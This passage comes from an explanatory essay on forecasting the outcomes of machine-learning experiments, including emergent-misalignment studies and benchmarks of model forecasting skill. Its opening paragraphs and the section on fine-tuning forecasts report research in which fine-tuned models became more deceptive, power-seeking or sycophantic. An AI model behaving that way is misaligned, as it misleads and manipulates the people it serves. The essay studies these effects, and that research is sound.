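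Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the questions with 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, such as deception and power seeking. They also compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to rule out damage from fine-tuning in general. They found the effect again in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it with both seeds, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. Turner, Soligo and colleagues had found it in a model with half a billion parameters, using bad advice instead of code. Researchers therefore have to specify the training data as well as the test when they say which models are vulnerable.

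The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that gave misaligned answers 11% of the time after one kind of fine-tuning. Adding an inoculation instruction during training cut this to 2% on the standard test, but under some other prompts the rate rose to 13%. A team that had preregistered only the standard test would have reported that the instruction worked.

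Graders also make mistakes. In one of Liu and colleagues' checks, a person judged 34 of 80 answers misaligned, while the automated grader had flagged only 14 of them. The sample deliberately included borderline cases, however. Accuracy can also vary with the behaviour and the grader. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores different kinds of misalignment separately and reports each grader's agreement with people, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For made-up facts, two graders scored 0.71 and 0.89, but the 95% interval for the lower score ran from 0.44 to 0.90.

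## How well can people and AI models predict experimental results?

Betley's team showed that emergent misalignment surprised other researchers, but this surprise is informative only if those researchers can usually predict such results. If they give every unusual finding a 5% probability, whether or not it turns out to be true, some true findings will surprise them, and we learn nothing from their surprise. The maze questionnaire was too small to measure anyone's skill at prediction.

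Researchers measure forecasting skill by comparing forecasts with a simple baseline, such as predicting that nothing will change. Several teams have recently done this for machine learning experiments, mostly with forecasts from AI models.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model could predict which of two competing methods from conference papers had won on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of methods and let it consult papers from before June 2024. On 1,585 newer pairs, it chose the better method 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

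Human experts did worse than the fine-tuned system. The team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing for a harder set of 45 pairs, with five researchers judging each pair. Their majority vote was right for 48.9% of the pairs, compared with 64.4% for the system. Even a panel of the best scorer on each topic, chosen with hindsight, reached only 60%. The system beat the majority vote by only seven pairs, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each answer. Still, the majority vote did no better than chance, which makes it a poor guide to which results are surprising.

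Models without the fine-tuning also seemed to be guessing, though the scoring may have hidden some skill in the ordinary GPT-4.1. The team asked every question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked a pair wrong if the two answers disagreed. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. GPT-4.1 scored 42% on 600 of the pairs and 53% when it could consult papers.

The system also predicted whether each of 33 unpublished ideas would beat its baseline, and was right 63.6% of the time. This is the cleanest test because no model could have read the results. However, random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

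### Errors that no forecaster can avoid

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models design experiments. In one part, a model reads the description of an experiment, along with earlier experiments from the same project and their scores, and predicts the new experiment's score on the validation data. Unlike choosing between two ideas, this requires the model to estimate how large the difference will be. The sample was 1,173 experiments from four tasks.

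Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the project, so an error of 1 equals that average change. They capped the scaled errors at 2. Using the project's last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.608, and using its best score so far gave 0.561.

Nobody could get the error down to zero, because an experiment gives a slightly different score each time someone runs it:

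score = average over many repeats + noise

A forecaster who knew the average result exactly would still miss because of noise. The average size of this miss is the irreducible error, which is about 0.8σ if the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. To estimate it, the team ran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new seeds. It was 0.211, about a third of the error from using the last score as the forecast.

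The team reports that models have closed half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which puts their error near 0.41. Measured from the stronger baseline of 0.561, they have closed about 43% of the gap. The lowest achievable error is probably higher than 0.211, because a coding agent can carry out the same description in different ways and the repeats did not include that variation. The models may therefore have closed a larger share of the gap than these figures indicate.

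In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose changes to working solutions for eight old machine learning competitions, then asked five models to predict the new scores. For the 269 ideas in the analysis, the best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, and the weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13. R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes in score, so 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some of the unexplained variation must be noise, but nobody can say how much because each idea was run only once.

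Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the change correctly for 82% of ideas, compared with about 50% for guessing. The team had told the models that proposed the ideas to make half of them improve the score and half worsen it, and the score moved as intended in at most about three-quarters of cases. Opus 5.5 did somewhat better than that without knowing which direction was intended.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes. When they fitted a line to Opus 5.5's predictions as a function of the actual changes, its slope was 0.61, so an actual change of 2 units went with a prediction of about 1.2. But good forecasts also look like this when results are partly unpredictable. The largest changes usually owe something to luck, and a forecaster shouldn't predict luck. To see whether the predictions were too timid, we need the opposite line, with the actual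 changes as a function of the predictions:

opposite slope = R² / original slope = 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

Each extra unit of predicted change went with only 0.8 units of actual change, so the predictions were slightly too extreme. The same calculation gives slopes between 0.62 and 0.72 for the other four models.

### Agents that register their own forecasts

Forecasters in both of these studies usually judged someone else's experiment, but Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had AI agents forecast the results of their own. Six models read seven recent papers on language models and proposed 415 small experiments. For each experiment, the agent registered a hypothesis and an event, such as a difference greater than 5 percentage points, and gave the event's probability. A separate model then tried to run every experiment.

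Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a baseline that predicted the event rate from the other six papers for every experiment.

A fresh copy of the same model, which was given only the paper and the registrations, did about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and read the code. The difference was 0.006 in the agent's favour, with a 95% interval from 0.021 in its favour to 0.009 against. The extra reading may have taught the agent nothing useful. Another possibility is that the registrations already contained everything that mattered, since each had to be detailed enough for a stranger to run the experiment. If so, outsiders can forecast a well-registered study as accurately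 as its authors can.

Whether an event occurs depends heavily on where the agent sets the threshold. Four agents tested the same idea about errors in a language model, and all three reviewing models judged that all four results supported it. Three agents had required a difference of more than 5 points, and their results met that threshold. The fourth had required more than 8 points, and its result fell short. Among the experiments that passed the quality checks, events occurred 25% of the time for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which usually set strict statistical thresholds, and 52% of the time for two Claude models, which rarely did. A forecaster who knew only each model's event rate would have scored about 0.22, nearly halfway from the base rate's score to the agents' score. Some of the apparent skill may therefore come from recognising strict thresholds.

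### Predicting what fine-tuning will do

Most of these experiments were about raising a score, but in *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy, more common. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 failures with multiple-choice questions. The 426 test cases paired the five most capable models with datasets that the forecasters had not trained on.

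Leading AI models did poorly when the team simply asked them for a probability. Their AUROC scores were between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the failure increased got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not.

Chen and colleagues made better predictions by splitting the task into two steps. An AI auditor reads samples of the training data and rates how strongly they encourage each failure. A logistic regression then combines four numbers: the rating for the failure being predicted, the highest rating for any failure, how often the predicted failure emerged in other training runs, and how often the model showed it before fine-tuning. This method reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score of 0.134. About 22% of the test cases showed an increase, so always predicting 22% would have given a Brier score of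 about 0.17.

The regression relied almost entirely on the highest rating for any failure, so the best predictor of deception was how strongly a dataset pushed towards bad behaviour of any kind. Chen and colleagues included this number because earlier work on emergent misalignment had suggested it, so their success doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted emergent misalignment before it was discovered. The forecasts also concern answers to multiple-choice questions. When the team used the ratings to clean real training data, the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

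A more direct approach is to train a model to predict its own fine-tuning. In a preliminary experiment, researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on slightly harmful advice about one subject, such as careers, and recorded how each copy answered questions about another, such as finance. They then trained the original model to give the same answers after seeing only a few examples of the harmful advice. This failed with a model of half a billion parameters, because the copies' answers depended almost entirely on the question rather than the training subject, which left little to learn. With a model of 4 billion parameters, the predictions beat every baseline on subjects the model had not trained on.

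However, anyone who knows about emergent misalignment could guess that training on harmful career advice leads to harmful financial advice. The researchers wanted to test the method on generalisation that people cannot predict, but failed to reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the method could have predicted emergent misalignment before Betley's team found it.

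### Does an explanation improve the forecast?

A forecaster can predict a result accurately without understanding why it occurs, and a convincing explanation may be useless for prediction. *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations by measuring whether they improve forecasts of the experiment they are about.

An AI agent first reads about a small machine learning system and a planned change to it, such as a stronger penalty on large parameters. The agent explains in writing what the change will do and why. A separate forecaster then predicts the effect of the change under three conditions. It sees only the description, or the description with the agent's explanation (the matched explanation), or the description with an explanation that the agent wrote for another case (the donor explanation). After the experiment, the team calculates two gains:

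gain over description = error with description alone − error with matched explanation

gain over donor = error with donor explanation − error with matched explanation

The donor condition, which gives forecasters an explanation borrowed from another case, is needed because any extra text might change a forecast, for example by prompting the forecaster to consider more possibilities. If the borrowed explanation helps as much as the right one, the benefit doesn't come from information specific to the case being forecast.

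The team finalized its forecasts for 336 cases before seeing the outcomes. The first study had 120 cases in an artificial learning environment. The second had 72 based on Tox21, a collection of laboratory tests on molecules, and the third had 144 based on 24 prediction tasks from OpenML, a public library of datasets. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the explanations and also made the forecasts, twice for each condition. The table gives the average absolute error, so lower is better within each row. The last two rows show later checks in which a related model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, made the forecasts.

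| Cases and quantity predicted | Description only | Matched explanation | Donor explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial environment, change in accuracy (points) | 3.09 | 3.02 | 3.05 |
| Artificial environment, change in loss | 0.227 | 0.191 | 0.241 |
| Tox21, change in AUROC | 0.0206 | 0.0204 | 0.0202 |
| OpenML, change in skill score | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.084 |
| OpenML again, with explanations in full | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.082 |
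| Check with a known mechanism, change in accuracy (points) | 6.39 | 3.80 | 8.15 (false explanation) |

None of the three main studies confirmed that matched explanations made forecasts more accurate than the description alone. The best result was for loss in the artificial environment, where the gain over the description was 0.036 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.081). The gain over donor explanations was clearer, at 0.051 (0.002 to 0.108), but donor explanations in that study described a different change and may have misled the forecaster. Matched explanations also made the forecaster's ranges for the loss more than nine times as wide. These ranges should have contained 80% of the results but contained only 51%, compared with 49% without an explanation.

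The Tox21 team registered the opposite hypothesis, that matched explanations would do harm. The team gave each forecast range a penalty equal to its width plus ten times the distance by which the result fell outside it. Matched explanations raised this penalty by 0.0026 compared with the description, less than the registered minimum of 0.005. The 95% interval ran from −0.010 to 0.017, so the data are compatible with a small benefit or a small harm.

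Two features of the design made a gain harder to find. In Tox21 and OpenML, the donor explanation covered the same change to the same task with a different seed, so it was often nearly as relevant as the matched explanation. The effects in paired Tox21 cases typically differed by 0.014, less than the forecasting error. This similarity weakens the comparison with donors, but not the comparison with the description alone. In the first OpenML test, the software that sorted explanations into fields returned nothing for 78 of the 144 cases, so more than half of the forecasters in the matched condition got an empty form. The team later supplied every explanation in full and still detected no gain.

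On Tox21, explanations made the forecasts more consistent but hardly changed their accuracy. The gap between two forecasts of the same case shrank by 64.5% with the matched explanation and 59.1% with the donor explanation. A plausible explanation can apparently make forecasters agree more without making them more accurate, which is a reason to distrust agreement among researchers who have all heard the same explanation.

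The forecaster could use a correct explanation, but a false one made its predictions worse. The researchers tested this with 40 tasks in which the data followed either a straight line or a curve, and the planned change helped only with curves. The description did not reveal which kind of task it was. A true note about the underlying pattern cut the error from 6.39 points to 3.80, and a false note raised it to 8.15. Repeated forecasts were more accurate with the true note than with no note, but they also differed more from each other.

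The true note contained a fact that the description left out, whereas the agents' explanations came from much the same information that the forecaster already had. In the main studies, the same model wrote the explanations and made the forecasts, so it could have worked out the same reasons itself. An explanation can be correct and still add nothing to what a particular forecaster knows, so their failure to help doesn't mean the explanations were false. A less expert forecaster might have gained more.

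New information seems to help models predict experimental results. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on more than 2,600 records of experiments. They found that adding research knowledge could improve the models' ranking of proposed changes more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer.

Nobody has yet reported such a test for explanations of why training produced a behaviour, but the flattering model would be a suitable case. Before training on the flattery-neutral ratings, the company could ask several groups of forecasters how much flattery will fall. One group would see only the plan, others would also read one of the three explanations, and another would read the plan and an explanation of some unrelated behaviour. If only the explanation that attributes the flattery to the raters improved the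 forecasts, that would be some evidence for it, even though its author wrote it after seeing the original model.

### Machine forecasts as a record of expectations

Surveys of experts take time to organise, and few research teams run them. An AI model can forecast every registered study for a small cost. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tests how good such forecasts are. Eva Vivalt, one of the economists behind the Social Science Prediction Platform, gave models the preregistrations of economics studies and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended.

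The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its average squared error was 0.021, with effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome. Predicting no effect every time gave an error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect from the other papers gave 0.035. The models' 80% ranges contained the result about 80% of the time. Forecasts were more accurate for studies with longer protocols.

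A registry could use a fixed model and prompt to forecast the result of each plan filed, and publish the forecast with the plan. If the result later seemed obvious, readers could check whether a model trained on the earlier literature had predicted it. The results the model fails to predict may differ from those that surprise researchers. For fine-tuning experiments, the registry would need a better method than simply asking the model for a probability, which did little better than guessing in Chen and colleagues' tests.

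When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it often recorded numerical predictions and rules for stopping an experiment early. With this change, it used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently as the standard version, but the 95% interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes no improvement. It also searched the literature more widely, so any gain may not have come from the predictions.

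Unlike people, a model with public parameters doesn't learn the result later. Someone could still ask a model whose training data ended in 2024 how likely it is that fine-tuning on insecure code leads to praise for dictators. But the wording of the question could give the answer away, as the maze questionnaire may have done. A researcher could also try several models and report the one that gave the real result the lowest probability. Mixing the real result with plausible false ones, as Betley's team did, would help with the first problem, and committing to the model and prompts in advance would prevent the second.

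### When the model has already seen the result

An AI model's forecast can't serve as a record of expectations if the result was in its training data. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) calls this temporal knowledge leakage and describes the resulting predictions as accurate but illegitimate.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't fully stop it from using that knowledge. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did better on questions settled before their training data ended than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of the gap. The later questions might have been harder, so the team also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier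 score of 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions settled after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reliably expose the leak either. In Li and colleagues' experiments, nearly 99% of the reasoning by models trained to reason at length contained no reference to later events, yet these models had a larger gap than the others. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* proposes splitting a model's reasoning into claims and checking when each became known. This can catch a fact the model states, but not knowledge that affects the probability without appearing in the text.

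A safer method is to use only results published after the model's training data ended, but developers' stated dates are approximate. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) searched the training data of the open model OLMo-2 for documents from the committee that sets US interest rates. The last one dated from November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff. That error was harmless because the documents ended before the stated date. But training data could also include a blog post or draft that revealed a result long before the paper came out. Vivalt therefore excluded studies whose findings had appeared anywhere in public before the test period, and asked the models to report any results they recalled.

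Old benchmarks are especially likely to have results that a model has already seen in training. Bansal and colleagues' eight tasks all came from past public competitions, so the models may have read about which methods worked, and their predictions could partly be recall. For a new training run, the company can avoid this problem by obtaining and publishing the forecast before the run begins.
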